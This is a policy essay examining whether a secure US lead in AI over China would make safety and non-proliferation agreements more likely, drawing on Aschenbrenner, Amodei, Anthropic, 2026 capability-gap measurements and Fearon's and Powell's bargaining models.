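# Negotiating from Strength: Would a Decisive AI Lead Make Later Agreements Easier?

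## The claim that a lead makes agreement easier

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build AI systems that can do the work of human experts in most fields, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Several writers on AI strategy hope the two states will eventually agree on safety rules, limits on who may hold the most dangerous systems, and assurances about how each will use its own. They disagree about when to negotiate. Some argue that the United States and its allies should first build a clear lead and then offer China a generous deal, because a rival with no hope of winning has more reason to sign. This argument follows an old idea in diplomacy that a state should build up its strength before negotiating.

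The leader in such a contest is the state whose AI developers are ahead. Advocates of this approach have in mind the United States, alone or leading a coalition of democracies, with China as its main rival.

### Three versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts from the military value of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human scientists. He expects that a state with billions of such systems working on weapons research could make decades of military progress in a few years. His comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years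 in superintelligence could produce the same mismatch. He also thinks the leader could probably find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent could use them.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty between evenly matched states has little chance, because either could break it too easily. Once it is clear that the United States "will decisively win", he would have it offer China and its other adversaries a deal. The United States would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In exchange, they would accept safety norms and a non-proliferation regime, meaning rules that stop more states and groups from acquiring the most dangerous systems. He expects China to accept because it will know that it cannot win and will have no option but to negotiate. He wants the United States to offer this deal to avoid a tense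 standoff or a last military attempt to sabotage Western AI projects.

The lead has a second use in his plan, which does not depend on China. He expects the most dangerous period to be the "intelligence explosion", when AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. A leader about two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could stop for six months in the middle of it to check that its systems were under control.

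Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar four months later in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, the American policy research organisation. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". It would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and to the machines that make them. The coalition would use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in return for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

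China would come later in this sequence. The coalition would first win over most of the world, isolating its worst adversaries until they too were better off giving up competition with the democracies in order to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei hopes that the coalition could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He calls the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and says that getting there would take extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance of carrot and stick.

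Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, turned the argument into policy advice. It describes two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028 and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese developers trail by only a few months. The paper says the prospects for productive engagement with China on AI safety "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", and it calls a lead a prerequisite for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states. It argues that a wide lead leaves more room for caution at home, because a close race pushes companies to release models without prudent testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It also argues that a wide lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, partly because other countries would rather join the stronger side.

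Anthropic does not say what China would receive. It supports talks with Chinese AI experts where possible, but its recommendations all concern the lead itself: tighter export controls on chips, action against Chinese laboratories that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and promotion of American AI abroad. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and would gain commercially from these measures, which is a reason to check its argument carefully.

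### Non-interference or democracy

In all three versions, strength comes before the bargain, but the bargains differ widely. Aschenbrenner would leave the Chinese Communist Party in charge of China. He considers its rule brutal and thinks its winning the race would endanger everyone, yet he writes that he does not know what the right values are, and he hopes that whoever holds superintelligence will let "radically different values" flourish.

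Amodei's coalition has political aims inside other countries. He wants democratic governments to use their better AI to "win the information war" by opening information channels that autocracies lack the technical means to block. He imagines a superhuman adviser on peaceful resistance in everyone's pocket, putting "a wind at the backs of dissidents". A government that relies on censorship would see all this as the most serious kind of interference.

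In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (2025), Anders Corr, publisher of the *Journal of Political Risk*, reads Amodei's plan as a sequence of steps. The democracies would first offer China the civilian benefits of AI on condition that Beijing stop its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. Corr approves of the plan and wants the G7 and NATO to start on it within months. From Beijing's perspective, this sequence is a peace offer followed by an attempt at regime change. Corr's reading goes further than Amodei's text, which does not mention Taiwan as a condition or lay out the steps in that order.

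Amodei's later writing is, if anything, harder on autocracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he says he is generally sceptical of most kinds of international cooperation on AI. He writes that a democratic coalition with the upper hand could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses, and he wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. He also raises, without quite adopting, the stronger position that autocracy may be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. He makes an exception for biological weapons, where he sees some chance of global restraint because even dictatorships do not want large bioterrorist attacks.

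The offers differ in timing as well. Aschenbrenner's depends on a recognisable moment of victory. Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage, with no single date on which either side would know that the time for the generous offer had come.

### What kind of lead

Words such as "lead", "advantage" and "winning" cover several situations, and a rival would respond differently to each. A lead is secure if rivals cannot close it by their own efforts, theft or sabotage within the period that matters. A front-runner's lead may not be secure. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated, with some uncertainty, that American models were at least several months ahead, but it treated a secure position as something the United States still had to win.

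A decisive strategic advantage is more than a lead, because a state that has one can get its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position. Aschenbrenner's "decisive military advantage", the ability to obliterate a rival's forces without taking significant casualties, comes close to it. A state might have a secure two-year lead in AI without a decisive strategic advantage, because a rival with a working nuclear deterrent could still refuse many of its demands.

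A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and enforce the rules of an international order. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who opposes the entente strategy, reported in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024) that some people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". Amodei does not use the word "hegemony", but a coalition that sets the terms on which powerful AI enters the world would play the role of a hegemon.

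A commitment is a promise the other side can rely on because, when the time comes, its maker will still have reason to keep it or will be unable to break it. A commitment problem arises when a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can prevent that.

### Three claims in one

"A lead makes agreement easier" can mean that the leader gets better terms, that an agreement becomes more likely, or that the rival ends up better off than it otherwise would. Advocates move between these meanings, but evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

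A lead can get a state better terms without increasing what a deal saves, as some invented figures show. Suppose the gains from advanced AI are worth 100 to two states together. While the states are level, a breakdown of talks would leave each with 35, because they would waste the other 30 on racing and conflict. That 35 is each state's outside option, what it gets if there is no agreement. A deal saves the 30, and if they share it equally, each ends up with 50. Now suppose one state pulls far ahead, so that a breakdown would leave it with 65 and the other with 5. A deal still saves 30, and if they again share it equally, the leader gets 80 and the follower 20.

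The lead improves the leader's terms, but in this example it doesn't make a deal more likely, because the two sides together still stand to gain 30 from one, as before. The follower gets 20 by signing and 5 by refusing, but 20 is much less than it would have got from a deal between equals, and even less than it would have had with no deal while the two were level. The example leaves out features of real bargaining such as fear, bad information and broken promises, and a lead might make agreement more or less likely through any of them.

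Aschenbrenner mainly claims that a lead makes agreement more likely, because China will negotiate once it knows it has lost. He also promises non-interference and shared benefits, which implies that China would do tolerably well under an agreement. Amodei says explicitly that the adversaries would eventually be better off taking the bargain, but he is comparing this with a future in which they stay isolated and face a superior enemy. Anthropic makes the claims about likelihood and terms, but says little about how China would fare.

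Tegmark compares the rival's gains with a different alternative, in which each country adopts national safety standards out of its own interest. He wants countries to go ahead with AI tools that people can control, but to hold back artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI at least as capable as humans at essentially all cognitive tasks), until someone can show that it is safe. The United States and China would then have a reason to harmonise their standards and press other countries to adopt them. He argues that both would end up far richer this way than either could by dominating the other. Compared with that outcome, even a generous settlement after an American victory might leave China worse off. He thinks the United States would be worse off too, because he expects the race to produce AI that nobody controls.

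### Five premises

A front-runner might get better terms simply because its rival is weak. The stronger claim is that a lead makes an agreement likely, and that this agreement would leave the rival better off and the world safer. That claim depends on all five of the following premises.

1. The lead is secure, and rivals can see that it is. These are separate conditions, since a state may be safely ahead without being able to prove it, or may look further ahead than it is. Amodei gives a reason to think that a lead could last: each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the leader's advantage may run away from its pursuers. Against that, Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that weak security at American laboratories made it trivial for China to steal their key methods, or the trained models themselves. Anthropic's worries in 2026 were smuggled chips, rented computing power abroad, and the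 copying of American models through their outputs.

2. A rival that cannot win prefers a deal to resistance. Aschenbrenner writes that such a rival has no other option, but he also fears sabotage, and in a note he describes a limited period in which every state will have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's AI data centres before that enemy pulls away for good. For the premise to hold, the offer must be worth more to the rival than an attack, and more than refusing to sign while it tries to catch up. Amodei's coalition would work on this calculation from the other side, by making isolation costly.

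3. The leader still wants to be generous when it no longer has to be. Aschenbrenner's practical motive for generosity is the fear of a standoff or of sabotage, and the more complete the leader's advantage, the less it has to fear. He concedes that it will be hard for anyone to resist the "terrible temptation" to use such power, and he puts his hope in the American constitutional tradition. Amodei worries that AI could let democratic governments get around the safeguards that restrain them at home, some of which he thinks are already eroding. A government that had slipped those restraints might also be a less reliable partner abroad.

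4. The rival can believe that the terms will last. Non-interference is a promise about the future conduct of a state that may by then face no equal. If the leader broke it, the rival might have no means of responding, and this is the commitment problem in an acute form. Aschenbrenner does not say what would hold Washington to its guarantee. Beijing can also read Corr's plan and Amodei's remarks about containing autocracies, and it has to judge whether the people who will one day hold the lead think as Aschenbrenner does or as they do.

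5. The deal comes in time to reduce the danger. Much depends on which danger. Aschenbrenner's agreement would govern what happens once victory is certain, above all the spread of superintelligence and of the weapons it makes possible, and a late deal could still help with those. It would do less about an accident or a loss of control during the race itself, and for that period he relies on the leader using its spare time well. Amodei's exception for biological weapons sits outside this timetable, because it rests on a fear that both sides already share, and neither has to win first.

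## Whether a lead can be secure and seen to be secure

The case for negotiating from strength starts from the premise that one state is safely ahead and its rival knows it. In 2026, estimates of the American lead over China in AI ranged from about two to nine months, well short of the one or two years that advocates hope for. The estimates differ partly because analysts measure different things.

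### Kinds of lead

Most people state a lead in months, usually meaning how long ago the leader's models reached the follower's current level. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A negotiator would care more about this gap, because it shows how long an advantage will last. But estimating it requires forecasts of computing power, talent and AI's help with research, so published figures usually give the backward-looking gap.

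A lead of the same number of months can mean very different gaps in capability. Suppose AI systems improve by one point a month on some scale, so that a follower six months behind is six points behind. If AI then takes over much of the research and progress speeds up to five points a month, a follower still six months behind will be thirty points behind. Aschenbrenner relies on this effect when he writes that a lead of mere months could be decisive. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate systems roughly as able as people from systems far more capable than people.

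A lead might also grow in months because, as Amodei says, AI helps to build better AI. Anthropic adds that computing power drives this process, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find more ways to improve its models. Nobody knows what would set the process off or where it would stop. A self-reinforcing lead should widen year after year, but measurements up to mid-2026 do not show this.

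A decisive strategic advantage requires much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for an advantage that would allow "complete world domination". Mateusz, who wrote a critique of AI racing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that being much more powerful is not enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but he judges that it failed in all three. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that a state would need an "overwhelming" advantage, beyond a decisive one, to get its way with negligible losses. A merely decisive advantage might still leave American cities at risk from whatever nuclear weapons China had left.

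### The gap in 2026

The longest series comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, which rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of capability. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap of between four and fourteen months. These figures cover models released up to December 2025.

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a different comparison, between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which their developers keep private. Since January the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is only a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States, though many people read it that way because Chinese companies make most of the leading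 open models. Some Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, and the open-weight comparison leaves those out.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, measures something narrower, which is how far open-weight models lag behind the best models at hacking. The institute gave models 70 hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as an Anthropic model from four months earlier. The institute also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. From these results, the institute puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

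AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests. It also warns that the figures do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI is mainly interested in defence, since the lag is the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download similar capabilities.

Measurements from later in the year do not show the gap continuing to narrow. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart tested a newer model by the Chinese company Moonshot. It beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at developing software exploits. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their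 two cyber figures alone don't show that the gap has widened.

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could reach nine months, because Washington had restricted the renting of chips abroad and American companies had made their models harder to copy. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47. The index's methods had recently changed, and some of the new tests lowered the Chinese scores slightly.

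Percentages give a very different impression. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at about 3%. Such percentages are hard to turn into a lead, because scores bunch together when a test is too easy to separate the best models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Businessweek trial in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most got full marks for function, while the cost ranged from about $4 for an Alibaba model to $49 for Anthropic's. A trial like this can help a business choose a model, but it is little evidence of which country is ahead.

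Other evidence suggests that the American lead is larger than public estimates. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones may underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

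Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead is a hope for 2028 that depends on policies that would benefit the company, and its evidence is mostly about compute. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. A lead in chips does not automatically produce an equal lead in models.

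The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk reports, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give a lead of about 13 months, roughly the bottom of Anthropic's range. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, reaching the top of the range, 24 months, would take more than seven doublings, or a ratio well over 100 to one, unless being ahead had started to speed up the leader's progress.

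### How leads leak

The observed gap is about half what the compute ratio predicts, and the Institute for Progress attributes the six-and-a-half-month difference to distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, defines distillation as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. Developers routinely do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over Chinese companies that do it to American models without permission.

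*China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (Wildeford and Bearman) reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese companies. ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, which focused on software engineering.

Researchers disagree about how much the copying matters. The six-and-a-half-month estimate rests on little evidence, including experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran on its own model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a rival's outputs give a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the campaigns Anthropic exposed had very mixed effects, and notes that outsiders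 can't tell how much use went undetected.

American companies have since made copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes some workarounds. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and a model can learn to reconstruct hidden reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When an American model writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can see each action it takes, and a rival can train on them.

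Compute leaks too. Anthropic cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close that gap, but the Senate had not followed by May. By November the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and Reuters had reported that the company behind the GLM models had delayed releases because it was short of chips.

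Theft could erase a lead much faster. Aschenbrenner thinks a spy could pass on the essential recipe for a leading model in a one-hour call, because Chinese engineers already know how to run large training projects. A spy who stole a finished automated AI researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with less caution. Delaney's partial answer is that even with identical models, China's shortage of compute might stop it from keeping up.

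Some knowledge spreads without any wrongdoing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip among researchers, moves between companies, and the reconstruction of methods from public information. Once one laboratory shows that something can be done, others try to repeat it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. ChinaTalk adds that followers can buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of the original price by waiting a few months. It compares the Chinese companies to a cyclist saving energy by riding close behind the leader, and estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

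If compute is the part of the lead that leaks most slowly, much depends on whether China can make its own chips. Advocates of a lead disagree about this. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought there was a very reasonable chance that China would soon produce adequate chips on a large scale, and he expected it to build power stations faster than the United States. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that Chinese manufacturers cannot make enough advanced chips or enough of the fast memory they require. Alvin Graylin, a critic of the export controls, predicts in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that they will speed up China's search for substitutes, though he too puts Chinese chips one or two generations behind. The evidence from 2026 favors Anthropic's view of the present, since Chinese companies themselves name compute as their main constraint, but it does not settle whether that constraint will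 last long enough to keep a lead secure.

### AI against a nuclear deterrent

A lead is not decisive while the rival's nuclear deterrent still works, and Aschenbrenner describes how superintelligence might defeat that deterrent. Better sensors and analysis would find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip into enemy territory, locate the nuclear forces and sabotage them. Robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles, as an example of what good defences can already do.

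The same example shows why the task is so hard. If 1% of 300 missiles get through, three arrive. Israel could absorb three conventional warheads, but three nuclear ones could destroy three cities. An attacker therefore has to be almost perfect, and has to be confident of this before attacking with weapons that nobody has used against a real nuclear force.

Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival noticed and intervened. A state can protect its command systems from hacking by cutting them off from outside networks. Tiny drones sent to jam every launcher would probably miss some, which might leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon raises a related doubt in a 2025 RAND collection. He argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to find and destroy nuclear forces or to build a leak-proof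 shield, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

Much of the dispute is about time. Aschenbrenner expects the interceptors and drones to come from an industrial boom built by robots, which would take years. In that time, a threatened state could build more missiles, add decoys or move its forces more often. Graylin points to American delays as well. The armed forces can take more than a year to certify a new AI model for classified work, and according to press reports, American planners recently used a 20-month-old model for operations against Iran. A short lead in software could end before the armed forces had new tools to use.

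These arguments make a quick, successful attack on China's deterrent unlikely, but they cannot rule one out, because nobody knows what superintelligent scientists would discover. Fear of such an attack could be dangerous even if the attack were impossible. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could make states quicker to fire in a crisis, and that it might tempt a weaker state that saw itself losing ground to let machines decide when to launch.

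### Whether the rival can see it

Even a secure lead might not persuade China to negotiate if Beijing did not believe in it. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often miss what they are meant to measure. Two governments can look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about who is stronger. Hidden hacking makes this worse because a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent has already compromised its systems.

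Some Chinese specialists admit that China is behind. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. But specialists can admit that a rival has the better model without admitting that the contest is over. A Chinese official who reads in *China Daily* that the gap is 3% has little reason to concede, and one who cares more about how widely AI is used in the economy can point to other measures. Graylin notes that in April 2026 Chinese models made up four of the six most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. He thinks China is competing mainly to put AI to use, and that Americans misread Beijing's aims when they describe a race to superintelligence.

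Delaney thinks China would see more than this suggests. He expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI development closely, because American companies probably cannot keep it out, and he puts the chance at about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He has doubts about how China would interpret what it learned, because many influential people there are sceptical that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and because it is harder to predict what an unprecedented technology will do than to steal its plans.

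The speed of progress creates a further difficulty. If AI improves slowly, China has time to notice the lead but also to catch up, so the lead may never become decisive. If AI improves very fast, the lead may become decisive before China has understood it. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months or years could be fast enough to give the United States a decisive advantage and slow enough for China to notice. An American plan that depends on China recognizing the lead needs progress to fall within that range, and even then, China might see the lead coming and act to stop it.

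The leader can be just as uncertain about its own position. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies could slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allowed. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She found that many Americans still believe China is about to win, although benchmarks consistently place it months behind. They see its engineers and electricity, for example, as signs of a hidden advantage. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot use the surplus for AI without advanced chips. Most of the leading Chinese-born researchers in the United States have also stayed there. Of 100 who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025.

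David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, expressed the same anxiety. He put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A government that thinks this way would not recognise when it had won, which is when Aschenbrenner's generous offer is supposed to come.

The United States could try to remove the doubt by showing what its systems can do, but a demonstration may shrink its lead. Chinese developers learn from American models once they can use them, so a public release helps them catch up. Keeping the best model inside the company protects the lead but also hides it from China. The problem would be worse with weapons. If the American navy proved to Beijing that it could track Chinese submarines, China would look for better ways to hide them.

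## What strength changes in a bargain

Even if the American lead were secure and Beijing could see it, the two governments would still have to agree on terms. Political scientists' standard model of how strength affects such a bargain comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why states go to war when both would do better to agree beforehand on its likely result and avoid the damage of fighting.

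### The range of possible deals

Two states, a leader and a rival, have to divide a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, the leader wins the whole prize with probability p, the rival wins it with probability 1 − p, and each side loses c whoever wins. War is worth p − c to the leader on average, so the leader accepts any share above that. It is worth 1 − p − c to the rival, so the rival accepts any deal that leaves the leader less than p + c. The deals between those limits make up the bargaining range, which is 2c wide, the sum of the two sides' losses from fighting. This model assumes that p stays the same while the states negotiate, so it leaves out the further concerns of a rival that expects to grow weaker.

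Suppose c is 0.1. A leader with a 60% chance of winning gets between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. With a 90% chance, it gets between 0.8 and 1.0, which leaves the rival 0.2 at most. The range is 0.2 wide in both cases, so strength gives the leader better terms but does not by itself make agreement more likely.

When the leader has a 90% chance of winning a war, war is worth nothing to the rival, which would accept almost any offer. This fits Aschenbrenner's claim that a beaten rival will have to negotiate, but the rival would also accept a deal at 60%, if the offer were better. Above 90%, the range of deals both sides would accept narrows, because the leader cannot take more than the whole prize. At 95%, the leader's share in those deals runs from 0.85 to 1.

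The costs in the model are relative to the value of the prize. If both governments believed that superintelligence would decide everything, the damage from a war might look small by comparison. If c were 0.02, the bargaining range would be only 0.04 wide, whoever was ahead.

Fearon also assumes that leaders dislike all-or-nothing gambles and that the two sides can divide the prize. He doubts that many prizes are indivisible. States can pay each other, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, or trade one issue against another. Rivals can also use lotteries, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Control of the first superintelligence might look like an exception, but Aschenbrenner's offer avoids the problem by leaving the lead with the United States and dividing only what comes with it.

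### Disagreement about who would win

A lead might still make agreement more likely by reducing disagreement about who would win a war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and in the model such disagreement can rule out a deal. Suppose the leader thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and the rival thinks its own chance is 50%. With c at 0.1, the leader wants at least 0.7 and the rival at least 0.4, a total of 1.1 when there is only 1 to share. At this value of c, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 120%. A government whose forces roughly match its opponent's can easily believe that it would win, but one that knows it is two years behind would find that harder. This is the best argument for expecting a clear lead to help.

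Fearon argues that rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of how a war would go, so their disagreement must come from private information, meaning facts that only one side knows. A government may know more than its opponent about the quality of its own army or how long its people would keep fighting. Both sides could avoid a war by sharing such facts, but each has a reason to mislead. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that an enemy can't prepare for it.

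A state that thinks it is far ahead can be wrong, and its confidence gives it a reason not to compromise. Before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904, Russian leaders, like most European observers, were almost certain that Russia would win. Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own untested army had improved. During 1903 the Tsar's government made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because it expected Japan, as the weaker side, to settle for less. Japan could not correct this mistake by announcing that its army was good, since the Russians would not have believed it.

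Fearon sets aside cases in which analysts have the same facts but interpret them differently because the world is complicated. Such cases could be common with AI.

Even if both sides agreed completely about their strength, each would have to guess how much the other would suffer rather than give in. Suppose the prize is worth 1, and the leader has a 90% chance of winning a war in which it would suffer damage worth 0.1. War is then worth 0.8 to the leader. The leader does not know whether the rival would suffer damage worth 0.1 or only 0.02. The rival would accept a demand for 0.92 of the prize in either case. It would accept a demand for almost the whole prize if it expected the greater damage, but would fight if it expected the smaller. The larger demand is better for the leader on average if the leader thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the rival would suffer the greater damage.

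If the leader has only a 60% chance of winning, the safe demand is 0.62, the risky one is about 0.7, and war is worth 0.5. The risky demand is again the better choice when the leader's confidence is above 60%. The lead has raised the demands without changing how confident the leader must be for risking war to be worthwhile.

Talking would not necessarily clear up the doubt. In July 1914, German leaders heard Russian warnings that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state that does not intend to fight can issue the same warning. A state that does intend to fight may therefore need to send a costly signal, an act whose expense or risk makes its warning more believable, such as mobilising troops. Such an act can also bring war closer. China might have to do something equally alarming to convince a far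 stronger United States that there were terms China would never accept.

### Preponderance and parity

Political scientists have long disagreed about which balance of power is safer. One school favours preponderance, in which one state is much stronger than the others. A. F. K. Organski argued that the stronger side would not need to fight to get what it wanted, while the weaker side would be foolish to try. The other school favours parity, because equal power restrains everybody's demands. In *Power Play*, Quinn and Wilkenfeld describe a further argument for parity, that states are more cautious when they cannot predict who would win, though Blainey saw the same uncertainty as a cause of war.

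Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, finds some truth in both positions. As a state weakens, it becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, but its opponent demands more. To see which effect is larger, he built a model in which two states take turns making offers and either can attack instead of replying. In his model, the danger of war depends on how far the balance of power differs from the existing division of benefits.

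Suppose two states each hold half of a prize worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. If the leader has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 to it, which is no more than it already has, so it can't credibly threaten war and the old division stands. If its chance rises to 90%, war is worth 0.8, and it can credibly threaten to overturn the division. The rival would concede just enough to prevent an attack if it knew the leader's exact costs. When it has to guess them, it will often offer a little less than would rule out an attack and accept some risk of war.

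If the present division of influence between Washington and Beijing reflects a more even balance of power, a large American lead would open this kind of gap between power and influence. Washington could keep the peace by asking for less than its power could win, but it would have to choose to do so. Powell's model does leave out the main benefit of a clear lead, because he assumes that both sides already agree on who would win. It also keeps the balance of power fixed and includes only two states.

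The statistical record does not settle the matter. When Powell reviewed the studies in 1996, he found almost every possible result:

- Siverson and Tennefoss found that parity was more stable.
- Kim and Moul, in separate work, found that preponderance was.
- Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that parity was safer in the nineteenth century and preponderance in the twentieth.
- Maoz found no significant relationship, and neither did Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman.
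- Mansfield found that war was least likely at both extremes, when power was either very even or very uneven.

Later research has not produced a consensus either, according to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025). *Power, territory, and interstate conflict* supports Powell's idea that the effect of power depends on who holds what. When the weaker of two states controls disputed territory, conflict becomes more likely as the other state grows stronger. In *Gravitating toward War*, Hegre (2008) accepts that a large gap in power may make war less likely, but he argues that large and powerful countries are more able to fight and have more incentive to do so. That would apply to the United States and China whatever the gap between them.

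These studies are weak evidence about an AI agreement. Several of their data sets start in 1815 or 1820 and stop before 1980, so most of the years they cover came before nuclear weapons. They also count wars or military disputes rather than agreements, so two states that avoid war count as a success even if they never agree on anything. And a general tendency might reveal little about a single pair of states. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war happened is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads.

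### Holding out for a permanent settlement

Negotiations can also stall because each side is waiting for the other to give way. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which agreement to adopt, and then each repeatedly decides whether to keep to it. Earlier theorists concentrated on the second stage and argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because a state that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. Fearon accepts this but points out that caring about the future also gives states more reason to hold out for good terms.

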